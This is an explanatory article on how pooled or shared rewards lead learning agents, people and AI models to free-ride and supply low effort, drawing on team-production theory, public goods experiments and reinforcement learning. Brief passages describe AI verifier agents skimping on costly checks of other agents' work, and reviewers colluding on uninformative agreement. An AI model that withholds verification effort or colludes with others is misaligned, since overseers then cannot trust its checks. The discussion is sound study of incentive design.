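# Pooled rewards and low effort among multiple learning agents

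## How a shared reward changes the effort of each agent

A reward pool is a reward that a group earns or is given and then distributes among its members. Examples are the tips that waiters put in one jar and the points that a team of game-playing programs scores for a win. Pooling can weaken each member's incentive to work hard. If four waiters share a jar equally, one who stays an hour longer bears all of the tiredness but keeps only a quarter of the extra tips. Economists study this as team production, and computer scientists met the same problem when they began to train several programs together on one score. It now also affects AI systems that check the work of other AI systems, because careful checking takes effort and most of the benefit goes to others.

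An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives rewards, such as a person, a firm or a program. Effort is anything that uses the agent's resources and raises the quality of its work. For people, effort is mostly labour. For language models, it is computation. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) points out that verifying a claim or flagging a risk uses tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), time and computing power, often for the benefit of another agent.

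A shared reward can be either split or common. A split reward divides the pool among the agents, so what one receives is not available to the others, while a common reward gives every agent the full team reward.

To predict an agent's effort, we find its best reply, which is the action that earns it the most while the others' actions stay the same. When every agent plays a best reply to the rest, the group is in a Nash equilibrium, and no agent gains by changing its action alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for every agent. In a low-effort equilibrium, the agents supply less effort than would be best for the group, or for whoever set the task. An agent free-rides when it supplies little effort but shares in the reward that the others' effort produces.

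### How agents learn from reward

Most of the agents in the later cases try actions and repeat those that bring reward, rather than working out an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn this way. Such a program has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents Q-learning and policy gradients as two methods for finding the policy with the highest expected reward over time.

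A Q-learning program keeps one number, the Q-value, for each action in each situation. The Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow if the program takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the program moves that action's Q-value part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the highest Q-value in the new situation. The learning rate sets how far it moves. If the old Q-value is 2, the sum is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new Q-value is 2.1. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally tries another.

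Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The program acts, compares the reward with its usual reward, and makes actions that earned more than usual slightly more likely.

The simplest way to use either method in a group is to give each agent its own learning program and let it treat the other agents as part of its environment. Such an agent is called an independent learner. Its environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), policy-gradient learners that run side by side may never settle, but if they do settle in a simple two-player game, they reach a Nash equilibrium. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (2024) also notes that gradient learners can fail in general games and need extra assumptions to reach an equilibrium. An equilibrium is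 therefore a sensible first guess at what trained agents will do, but they may not reach one.

### Five reward rules

The rules below cover most of the later cases. The right-hand column shows how low effort fares as a strategy when the agents interact only once and each cares only about its own reward minus its own cost.

| Reward rule | What one agent receives | Standing of low effort |
|---|---|---|
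| Equal split of output | An equal fraction of what the group produces | Best reply, whatever the others do |
| Common reward | The whole team reward, copied | Not a best reply when efforts simply add up |
| Fixed pool split in proportion to output | A fraction of the pool equal to its fraction of total output | Not an equilibrium; agents can hold to it only by colluding |
| Pay set by the lowest effort | An amount that rises with the lowest effort in the group | One of several equilibria |
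| Pay for agreement | A payment when its report matches another agent's | One of several equilibria, and possibly the one that pays the agents best |

### Splitting the output equally

Suppose four agents produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and effort e has a cost of e²/2 to the agent. The marginal cost of effort (the added cost per unit of a small increase) is then e, so it rises with effort. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 to output, so the group's surplus, output minus total cost, is largest when each agent's marginal cost is 1, which happens at e = 1. Output is then 4, the four costs of 1/2 total 2, and the surplus is 2.

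Under an equal split, each agent bears the whole marginal cost of its effort but keeps only a quarter of the extra output, so it stops at e = 0.25. When all four agents do this, output falls to 1 and total cost to 0.125, which leaves a surplus of 0.875 where 2 was possible. An effort of 0.25 is a dominant strategy because it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. Suppose all four begin at 1 and net 0.5 each. If one agent drops to 0.25, its share of output falls from 1 to about 0.81, but its cost falls from 0.5 to 0.03, so it nets 0.78. The other three now net 0.31 each. Once they also drop to 0.25, every agent nets 0.22.

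Larger groups fall further short of the surplus they could achieve. With n agents, each supplies effort of 1/n, and the total surplus is 1 − 1/(2n), compared with a possible n/2. A hundred agents would produce a surplus of 0.995 out of a possible 50, only 0.12 more than four agents would produce.

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) applies the team-production model to software teams and to groups of AI agents that share in a system's success while each uses its own computing budget. Yu and Pant call the equilibrium under pure self-interest "universal shirking", which is too strong if it means that nobody does anything. Effort in the example falls only to a quarter of the best level, because the first bit of effort takes almost nothing from the agent. It would fall to zero if every unit of effort took the same amount from the agent and that amount exceeded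 the agent's share of what the unit produced.

When people share a reward equally, their effort falls slowly towards the level that self-interest predicts. Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, put students in anonymous groups of six and had each choose a number from 0 to 100, at a cost of the number squared divided by 100. The group's output was the sum of the numbers plus a random shock of up to 40 in either direction. Each unit of output brought in 1.5, and the six students divided the revenue equally. The group did best if every student chose 75, but each student's dominant strategy was 12.5. After each round, the students saw the group's output but not one another's choices. Their mean choice fell from 34.86 in the first round to 18.63 in the twenty-fifth. It stayed above the dominant strategy throughout, but was less than half of the best number for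 the group.

### Why no other way of dividing the output solves the problem

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no rule for dividing the output makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium, even if the rule uses unequal shares, bonuses or fines. (Moral hazard is the problem of paying for an action that nobody can observe.) The result holds under conditions set out in lecture notes by Border (2004), also titled *Moral hazard in teams*. There are at least two agents, and the efficient plan has everyone doing some work. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, at a rate that never increases, and costs rise smoothly at a rate that never falls. Pay can depend only on total output, since nobody observes individual effort, and the payments always add up to exactly the output.

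The proof relies on the fact that an agent chooses the efficient effort only if it receives the full marginal return, meaning its reward rises by one unit for each extra unit of output. Four agents would together need four extra units of reward for each extra unit of output, but only one is available.

Border calls this version a "fake proof" because it assumes that pay varies smoothly with output, and a bonus paid at a threshold does not. The complete proof also covers jumps in pay. Suppose the efficient level of effort is 1 for each of the four agents in the example, and output falls 0.01 short of what that effort would produce. Any one agent could have caused the shortfall by reducing effort by 0.01, saving almost 0.01 in effort cost. Because nobody can tell which agent did so, the rule must cut every agent's pay by about 0.01 to deter them all, for a total of about 0.04. But payments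 that always add up to output can fall by only 0.01 in total, because that is how much output fell.

The solution is to withhold some of the output from the agents. For example, each agent could receive 0.9 if total output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. If the other three each supply an effort of 1, an agent nets 0.4 by doing the same and nothing by idling. Holmstrom saw a role for a principal, an outsider who administers such a scheme, and suggested that this is why firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships. However, it is also an equilibrium for all four agents to do nothing, because one agent working alone would have to supply an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to win 0.9.

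Nalbantian and Schotter tested schemes with group targets on their students and found that a contest between two teams within the firm produced more output than any of these schemes. Habit also affected effort. Groups that had first gone through 25 rounds of equal splitting worked less under a new scheme than groups that started with that scheme. Inspecting individuals could produce high effort, but only if inspections were very likely, which made them expensive.

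Later work has identified limits to the theorem. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that throwing money away does not generally restore efficient effort when the agents are risk-averse. A balanced scheme sometimes can, and the one that works most widely is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low. *Joint Production in Teams* drops the assumption that output is a single number. With four agents who each choose one level of effort, two dimensions of output are generally enough to achieve efficient effort with a balanced budget. Intuitively, the pattern of a shortfall across two measures can help show who caused it.

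### Copying the reward

A common reward gives each agent the full marginal return by construction. In the example, an agent's payoff becomes the whole output minus its own cost, and its best reply is e = 1, the efficient effort. If the reward is paid in money, this is expensive, because the four agents together collect 16 for an output of 4. An employer could recover the difference by charging each agent a fixed fee of 3, but then net payments equal output only when output is exactly 4. Net payments are 3.6 at an output of 3.9 and 4.4 at an output of 4.1, so someone outside the team must keep the surplus of 0.3 in the first case and cover the shortfall of 0.3 in the second.

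A training reward, by contrast, is a number that a program can copy in full to every agent. Holmström's limit comes from having to balance a budget. The designer of a training run has no such budget, so dividing the reward among agents creates an avoidable difficulty. Copying the reward is the usual starting point. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which trains teams of language models, describes giving every agent the same final reward as the simplest baseline.

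Giving each of four agents a full copy of the team reward R, instead of a quarter of it, helps only if effort carries a private penalty. Without one, both schemes favor the same behavior, because whatever maximizes R also maximizes R/4. Suppose the designer adds a length penalty for every token a model writes. If each agent bears its own penalty in full but receives a quarter of the team reward, the penalty weighs four times as much relative to success, and agents have reason to think less. Copying the team reward removes this distortion. So does subtracting everyone's penalties from the team reward before dividing it, because each agent then bears a quarter of all penalties and receives a quarter of all output, and the best effort in the example is 1 again.

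Malenfant tested this comparison on language models. In a text game for two agents, an agent either answers its own question for 0.35 points or pays a fee to uncover a hazard in its partner's case, which earns the pair a team reward of 1 point in total. Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied the agent's share of that point. Checking earns the agent more than answering only when its share exceeds 0.35 plus the fee. With an equal split, any fee above 0.15 makes checking worse for the agent, even when it would earn the pair more overall.

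OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always checked when the payoff from checking was just above break-even and never when it was just below. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra checked in 404 of 405 decisions just above break-even and in none of 405 just below. Anthropic's Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the decisions in which it lost by doing so, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. None of these models had trained on the game, so their dispositions were already in place before they played it. A best-reply calculation identifies what the reward favours, but how far an agent follows it has to be measured separately.

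### The noise in a common reward

A common reward removes the motive to free-ride but makes learning harder. When an agent raises its effort, the team's reward may rise or fall, mostly because of what the other agents do. If the four agents in the example vary their efforts independently and by the same amount, then for any one agent, three quarters of the variation in output comes from the other three. Working out how much each agent's action contributed to the joint result is called the credit assignment problem.

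A classic answer is the difference reward, which is the team reward minus what the team would have earned without the agent, or with a default action in its place. In the example, if the default is zero effort, the difference reward is the agent's own effort. The subtracted part does not depend on what the agent does, so the agent's best reply is the same as under the common reward, but the learning signal is better. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) summarises other methods, which keep the team reward and estimate contributions inside the learning algorithm.

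Difference rewards can substantially improve on a shared reward. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained eight simulated ground crews and aircraft to fight a spreading fire. Some training runs gave every agent the same team reward. Others gave each agent a difference reward, which the simulator computed by replaying each step with the same random events but without that agent's firefighting. The final burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 26.6% with the shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. The reward did not penalize effort, so free-riding in the economists' sense cannot account for the gap. Agents with the shared reward had an incentive to do better but were slower to learn how. Replacing the replay with a neural network that estimated each agent's contribution did no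 better than the shared reward. Such networks predicted the team's total quite well, but their estimates of individual credit were 9 to 42 times too large.

### Competing for a fixed pool

Suppose next that the pool is fixed at 16, each unit of output costs the agent that produces it 1, and each agent's share of the pool equals its share of total output. Economists call this a lottery contest or Tullock contest. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) gives Bitcoin mining as an example, since a miner's chance of collecting the next reward is proportional to the computing power it pays for.

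An agent that spends x while the others together spend S nets 16x/(x + S) − x. Its best reply is √(16S) − S. If three others spend 3 each, S is 9 and the best reply is 12 − 9 = 3. Four agents spending 3 each are therefore in equilibrium, and Ghosh and Goldberg note that a contest of this kind has only one equilibrium. Each agent receives 4, spends 3 and nets 1. The general formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the same result.

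All four agents would gain by spending less. If each spent 1, each would still receive 4 and would net 3. But an agent facing three others who spend 1 does best by spending about 3.9, which nets it 5.1 and leaves each of the others with 1.3. Restraint is therefore not an equilibrium of a single contest. It can last only if the contest is repeated and a breach brings retaliation in later rounds. When competitors hold back in this way, to their joint benefit and without an explicit agreement, it is called tacit collusion. The incentive is the reverse of the one under an equal split, because an agent's extra output here reduces the others' rewards instead of increasing them.

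As a group grows, each agent exerts less effort, but total effort rises. Two agents would exert 4 units each, four agents 3 each, and ten agents 1.44 each, for totals of 8, 12 and 14.4. A fall in individual effort as the group grows is therefore not enough to show free-riding. High effort is useful if the designer values the output, but if the output serves only to decide who gets what, the 12 units of work from four agents are wasted.

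Identical agents can find the equilibrium with a very simple learning rule. Suppose two agents take turns, each playing its best reply to the other's last choice. If the first spends 1, the second answers with 3, the first with 3.93, and the second with almost exactly 4, the equilibrium. Ghosh and Goldberg proved that identical agents always converge rapidly, but that two agents with unequal costs may never converge. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extended the result for identical agents to costs that rise ever more steeply. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) showed that even unequal agents converge if they adjust continuously instead of in jumps. So if identical learners in such a contest stay far below the equilibrium effort, the reward rule for a single round does not explain why.

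### Rules with several equilibria

In some tasks, the result depends on the weakest contribution. Suppose the cost of effort is still e²/2 and each of the four agents receives a reward equal to the lowest effort among them. If everyone works at 0.6, an agent that does more incurs a higher cost for the same reward. An agent that does slightly less loses 1 in reward for each unit of effort it withholds and saves only 0.6 in cost. Hence 0.6 is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is every other common level between 0 and 1. All four agents prefer level 1, where each nets 0.5. Their expectations of one another can keep them from reaching it, because an agent that expects another to stop at 0.2 does best to stop there too.

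Holmström's theorem also does not apply to this rule when the budget balances. Let output be four times the lowest effort, so that the payments use it up exactly. The efficient effort is still 1, and it is an equilibrium. The theorem requires that each agent can raise output alone, and here none can. Its proof fails because an agent that reduces its effort by 0.01 lowers output by 0.04, which is enough to cut everyone's pay by 0.01. A common reward can have a low-effort equilibrium for a similar reason if the task succeeds only when every agent does its part, since no agent can make it succeed alone.

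A designer who cannot check agents' work can reward them for agreeing with each other. Suppose two reviewers each report whether a paper is good or bad, when both are equally likely. Careful reading reveals the answer but subtracts 0.2 from a reviewer's payoff, and each reviewer earns 1 when their reports match. If both read carefully, each nets 0.8. If one guesses without reading while the other reads, the guesser matches half the time and nets 0.5, so careful reading by both is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for both to report "good" on every paper without reading, and this nets each of them 1. Game theorists would call this an uninformative equilibrium, since the matching reports carry no information about the papers. This problem is harder than the weakest-part task because the reviewers would lose by moving to high effort, whereas the agents in that task would welcome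 the move.

### Three causes of low effort

It is not possible to tell why agents do little from a record of their low effort alone. Three different causes appear in the later cases. A useful test is to hold the other agents' behaviour fixed and work out what one agent would earn by working harder.

If an agent would earn less by working harder, however hard the others worked, the incentive causes its low effort. This can happen when the agents split their output equally. The remedy has to change what the agent receives or the penalty for its effort.

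If an agent would earn less by working harder only because the others are doing little, the low effort is caused by a failure to coordinate. The group is in one equilibrium although another with more effort exists, and changing one agent achieves nothing. Collusion also involves coordination, but it is successful from the agents' point of view. In a repeated contest, a colluding agent that worked harder would gain at once but lose later, when the others responded.

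The remaining possibility is that the agent would earn more by working harder, both now and later, but has not learned to. This failure can come from a noisy common reward, too little experimentation, or a teammate that became competent first and left the agent nothing obvious to do. The last of these is one route to what researchers call a lazy agent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) treats equilibrium selection and credit assignment as separate challenges. The distinction matters in practice because a cleaner reward signal does not help a group whose members have correctly learned to do little.

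Collusion and faulty learning are the hardest pair to tell apart. In both, an agent repeatedly passes up an immediate gain, and the logs can be identical. A researcher therefore has to intervene by making one agent work harder for a few rounds and watching whether the others punish it.

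## Public goods games played by people and by simple learning algorithms

Economists usually study free-riding with the linear public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and privately decide how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among the players, who also keep any tokens they held back. Contributing represents effort because it raises the group's total but leaves the contributor with less.

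Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, split equally among the four players, so each receives 0.4. The contributor loses 0.6 of a token, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. If all four contribute their 20 tokens, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each player earns 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider keeps 20 and receives a quarter of 96, for a total of 44, and the contributors earn 24 each.

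A player loses 0.6 per token contributed whatever the others do, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy. The loss is the same for every token, so self-interest leads to zero contribution rather than the small positive effort it leads to under the equal split that Nalbantian and Schotter tested. Playing several rounds with the same people does not change this if everyone knows which round is last. Nobody gains from contributing in the last round, so nobody has a reason to earn goodwill in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

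### Contributions start near half and then fall

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected 237 public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Players contributed 49% of their tokens on average in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, a player with 20 tokens would give about 10 in the first round and between 5 and 6 in the tenth. An earlier survey by the economist John Ledyard, which Nalbantian and Schotter cite, reported that contributions started at about half and fell to about 11% as the game was repeated.

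Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is conditional cooperation, which is people's willingness to contribute if others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked each player how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. About half of the 44 students gave more when the others gave more, and about three in ten gave nothing in every case. *The determinants of trust* used the same method with large samples in six OECD countries, and measured conditional cooperation by how steeply a person's stated contribution rises with the others' average.

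When players cooperate conditionally, a single free-rider can make contributions collapse even if everyone else is willing to give. Suppose three players start by contributing 10 tokens each and afterwards match the average of their groupmates' last contributions, while a fourth player never gives anything. The three players' contributions fall to 6.7 tokens each in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3 in the fourth. Contributions in real groups decline more slowly than this.

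The rival explanation is payoff-based learning. On this account, many players begin unsure how the game works, contribute a middling amount, and then adjust it according to what they earn. Contributing less usually earns more, so they drift towards zero. If so, contributions decline because players are finding their best reply, and first-round contributions are partly mistakes.

These explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary experiment because when groupmates contribute more, a player sees more cooperation and also earns more. If the player then contributes more, either could be the reason.

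### Playing without knowing that there is a group

One way to separate them is to hide the group from the players. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) analysed an experiment in which 236 people could put up to 40 coins a round into a "black box". The instructions described a mathematical function, with a random component, that converted inputs into payouts. The players were actually playing a public goods game, in groups of four that changed every round. They saw only their own contributions and earnings. In a standard version of the game, players knew the rules and saw their groupmates' contributions. An enhanced version also showed everyone's earnings.

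Contributions in the black box and in the standard game followed nearly the same path, starting at 40–50% and ending at about 15%, according to the summary in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022). Black-box players could not have been giving out of kindness to groupmates or holding back out of disappointment with them, so payoff-based learning is enough to produce the typical decline. The match does not prove that players in the standard game were learning in the same way, because different processes could produce similar averages.

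Nax and colleagues found that after their earnings fell, black-box players were about 12% less likely to repeat their last contribution, and they made bigger changes to it. They were also more likely to undo a change if it had lowered their earnings. Players who had full information about the game showed the same habits.

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared several behavioural rules and found that trying to increase one's own income explained choices best. The researchers add, in an article for the news site PsyPost, that this rule fitted all three versions of the game, whereas a rule of giving more to cooperative groupmates fitted only the standard version and no longer fitted once players saw everyone's earnings. Players who fully understood the game could have calculated those earnings themselves,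 so displaying them should not have affected their choices.

### How much a player can learn from its own earnings

Payoff-based learning is slow when other players' choices affect a player's earnings much more than its own choices do. In the game with 20 tokens, a player's own choice can change its earnings by at most 12 tokens, while the other three players' choices can change them by up to 24. If the others contribute at random, a player who gives one token more than in the last round still sees its earnings rise about 46% of the time. This misleading result occurs only about 15% of the time when the player gives 10 tokens more.

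Burton-Chellew and West measure this by the fraction of the possible range of a player's earnings that the player controls, which they call influence. If each contributed coin returns m < 1 to each of N players, influence is (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)], which is one third in the standard game. They ran black boxes with three combinations of group size and return, using 20 coins per round. Their 2022 study repeated these with computer players that contributed at random, and extended the two difficult cases to 40 rounds.

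| Group size | Return per coin | Influence | Final contribution, 16 rounds, human groupmates | Final contribution, 40 rounds, computer groupmates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 3.0 coins | Not run |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | 10.1 coins | 6.2 coins |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | 10.3 coins | 5.4 coins |

When players had high influence, they learned to give little within 16 rounds. When they had low influence, they were still giving about half by then, but gave clearly less after 40 rounds. A short experiment with a large group could therefore make people look more cooperative than they would be after more practice.

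The 237 published games show the same pattern, with slower declines in larger groups and at higher returns. This evidence is ambiguous on its own, because an altruist also has more reason to contribute when each token does more good or reaches more people. The black-box results help because those players did not know that anyone else could benefit. Games in which a token returns more than 1 to its contributor also help. Selfish and generous players should both contribute everything in such games, but across ten of them, players began by contributing about 66%, which mistakes explain better than generosity does.

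### Objections and a test within the ordinary game

Critics can reply that a black box is a different game, and that people may behave differently when they know others are involved. Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge another objection to experiments with known computer partners, which is that people might feel an urge to help even a computer.

To avoid both problems, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, kept the ordinary game and varied only the feedback. In Lausanne, 616 participants played nine rounds of the four-player game. After each round, some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only their groupmates' contributions, some saw both and some saw neither. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points a round faster when players saw their earnings than when they saw contributions. Seeing groupmates'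 contributions had little or no effect on the decline.

This is a strong test because someone who understands the rules can work out either kind of feedback from the other. For example, a player who gave 10 tokens and earned 22 can calculate that the others gave 20 in total. Players who understood the game and reacted to how much their groupmates gave on average should therefore have behaved the same way with either kind of feedback.

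Researchers still disagree about how many people are confused. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, made participants answer every question in a quiz correctly before playing, and concluded that only 2.5% to 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74% of participants in the second of the two experiments still gave the wrong answer to a comprehension question from earlier research. A version of that question asks whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible should base their contribution on what others give, and the right answer is no. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, point out that Wang and colleagues had no comparison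 group with a shorter quiz, so could not tell whether the quiz had removed the confusion.

*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) supports Wang and colleagues. Only 2.8% of its participants reported not fully understanding the task, and excluding them did not change the results. However, people who misunderstand a game may not know it. Estimates of misunderstanding range from under 5% to 74% depending on the question used, so they cannot establish how many first-round contributions are mistakes. The feedback experiment is better evidence about the decline in contributions, and it favours payoff-based learning.

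### Paying to punish free-riders

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter let students punish one another in a public goods game. The students played in groups of four, with new groupmates every round. Each had 20 units, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each member of the group. After seeing the contributions, a player could pay 1 unit to take 3 units from another player. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it was not. More than four fifths of the students punished someone at least once.

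The threat of punishment works by changing a free-rider's best reply. A player who holds back all 20 tokens gains 12, and groupmates can cancel that gain by spending 4 of their own tokens to take 12 away. But the punishers bear the cost alone, while everyone in the free-rider's later groups shares the benefit. Punishing is therefore a public good too, and a player who cared only about income would leave it to others. Payoff-based learning does not easily explain why people kept punishing strangers they would not meet again, since each punishment visibly lowered their own earnings.

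Punishment can also reduce the group's total earnings. Each unit spent on it removes 4 units from the group, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. An extra contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so each unit of punishment must lead to nearly seven extra tokens to make up for the loss. Whether it does depends partly on how many rounds are left. High contributions alone are therefore not evidence that punishment has raised the group's earnings.

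### Changing the pay rule

An employer can change the incentive directly instead of relying on workers to punish one another. The other schemes that Nalbantian and Schotter tested were meant to do this.

In the contest between teams, each team of six divided its own revenue equally, but the team with the lower output paid the winning team 360, or 60 per member. Winning instead of losing was worth 120 to each student. When the teams were level, one more unit of effort raised the chance of winning by about 1 in 80, which was worth about 1.5 to the student. The same unit earned the student only 0.25 through the equal split. At 75, the effort level that was best for the group, the marginal cost of effort was 1.5, so competition made that much effort worthwhile. The transfer also kept the budget balanced. Holmström's theorem does not rule this out, because pay depended on both teams' outputs,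 not on a single total.

Under one group-target scheme, the six students shared all revenue if their output reached 450, the total if each chose 75, and received almost nothing if it fell short. In the first five rounds after a spell of equal splitting, this worked about as well as competition. Effort then collapsed in groups that kept missing the target. Lowering the target to 240 or removing the random shocks to output did not make the scheme as productive as competition. Under a fixed target, which competing teams did not have, each member's reward depends on whether the others do their part, and after a few failures everyone can come to believe that effort is wasted.

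Inspections in the scheme had to be frequent to make working pay better than doing nothing. A student received a wage of 112.5, or only 18.75 if an inspection found an effort below 75. An effort of 75 cost the student 56.25, leaving 56.25. With a 70% chance of inspection, doing nothing earned 46.9 on average, and the median student worked at the required level. With a 30% chance, doing nothing earned 84.4 on average, and the median effort was close to zero in groups that had previously faced frequent inspections. The two choices pay the same when the chance of inspection is 60%, so an employer who inspects half the time would pay for many inspections and still give workers a reason to shirk.

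Groups that switched to equal splitting from a more productive scheme began to shirk, however hard they had worked before. By contrast, a history of equal splitting did lasting harm under later schemes. Trust built up under one rule seems to help under the next when high effort is an equilibrium, but it did not keep effort high when doing little was the dominant strategy.

Competition can make results worse when the competitors need one another's help. In a laboratory experiment, Dutcher (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, found that competitive pay generally produced worse results than non-competitive pay. Larger bonuses did not raise effort enough to make up for the help people stopped giving. Nalbantian and Schotter's teams could not help or sabotage each other, which suited them to a contest.

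### Why independent Q-learners usually stop contributing

A simple learning program's contributions can decline as a person's do in the black box. For example, an independent Q-learner might keep one Q-value for each contribution from 0 to 20 and have no information about earlier rounds. If the other players contribute S tokens in total, it earns 20 − 0.6c + 0.4S by contributing c tokens. The 0.4S is the same for every choice, and so is the estimate of later rewards, because every choice leads to the same situation. With enough experience, contributing nothing therefore comes to have the highest Q-value.

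When all four agents learn this way, S falls, but giving nothing remains the best choice at every stage. Contributions need not reach zero. If each agent picks a random contribution in one round out of ten and gives nothing otherwise, each agent still contributes about one token per round on average. This remainder comes from experimentation and is not evidence of a willingness to cooperate.

Learning algorithms, like people, can fail to settle on the best reply when their choices have little influence on their own earnings. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, simulated groups of five Q-learners. An agent gave up 1 to contribute, and every member, including the contributor, received 0.9, so withholding always earned 0.1 more. With a high learning rate and little weight on later rewards, agents still contributed about 85% of the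 time. An agent's own choice changed its earnings by less than 3% of their possible range. A high learning rate probably adds to the problem, because each Q-value then mostly reflects the last payoff from that action, which also depends on what the others did. Poor learning helped the group here, but a designer could not count on that if the agents later learned more accurately.

### What makes learning agents contribute

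Information about earlier rounds can give an agent a reason to contribute. If its groupmates respond to what it did last time, giving a token now can lead them to give more later. In the four-player game, the three others would each have to add more than half a token in the next round to outweigh the 0.6 that the agent gave up. They would have to add more if the agent discounts later rewards, or less if their response lasts for several rounds.

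*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Q-learners cooperated most when a low learning rate preserved past experience and later rewards counted heavily. They came to repeat an action after a good result and switch after a bad one. Mintz and Fu found that nearly the opposite settings were best for contributions, but their agents had no information about earlier rounds. Giving weight to later rewards helps only if an agent can detect that its present choice affects them.

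Network structure matters because an agent on a network plays with particular neighbours rather than the whole population. In one study that Zheng and colleagues review, Q-learners on a grid could observe whether contributors or free-riders were more common around them. They began to contribute at a substantially lower multiplier than agents that copied successful neighbours. In another study, agents belonged to overlapping groups, and contributions rose in two jumps as the multiplier increased, first from none to a moderate level and then to a high one.

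Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derived conditions under which contributing spreads and found that it can spread on almost all networks. Star-shaped networks, with one agent at the centre linked to all the others, were especially favourable. The result applies when payoffs only weakly affect which strategies spread. It comes from a model of evolving populations, so Q-learners on the same networks may not contribute.

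Letting agents stay out of the game can also raise contributions, but the effect doesn't always last. In the grid study, giving agents the option to take a safe payoff on their own further lowered the multiplier needed for contributions. *Learning to play public good games* (Bladon and Galla, 2011) showed that the same option can produce cycles. Free-riding earns the most when most agents contribute, staying out earns the most when most free-ride, and contributing becomes attractive again once most have left. Learners that quickly forgot old payoffs settled into a steady mixture of the three actions, while those with longer memories kept cycling and could look cooperative if measured at the right moment.

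A designer can also add to the rewards. Zheng and colleagues report that rewards that adapt during the game can greatly increase contributions, even among Q-learners that observe only their own past actions. In the four-player game, a bonus above 0.6 per token makes contributing each player's best choice. If everyone contributes, a bonus of 0.6 on 80 tokens comes to 48, which equals the entire gain from cooperation. This would matter to an employer who had to pay the bonus, but not to the designer of a training run, where rewards are only numbers.

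Giving each agent a stake in the others' payoffs has a similar effect. *SA-IGA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces a learner for two-player games that maximises a weighted mix of its own payoff and the average payoff of all agents. In the four-player public goods game, contributing a token lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the average by 0.15. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if the average gets more than 80% of the weight, so an agent with a mild concern for others would contribute nothing. The learner also adjusts the weight on the average during play, raising it when the agent earns more than average and lowering it when the agent earns less. This protects the learner from selfish opponents, but a contributor surrounded by free-riders would soon stop contributing.

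Changing one agent's reward may have only a modest effect on the rest of the group. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, programmed three simulated players to behave like conditional cooperators and trained a fourth to increase their contributions by example. Total contributions were 8% to 9% higher than in groups of four conditional cooperators.

A designer can instead penalize agents for the harm they do to others. Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, using Q-learners that moved around a ring of locations. Some agents always produced a shared resource and others never did, so the agents learned only where to go. When the producers learned from their own payoffs, they crowded into the richest locations, and the population's total payoff was 1,759, compared with 2,199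 when all agents moved at random. Penalizing each agent during training for the crowding it imposed on others recovered much of the loss.

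## Games in which the lowest effort sets everyone's reward

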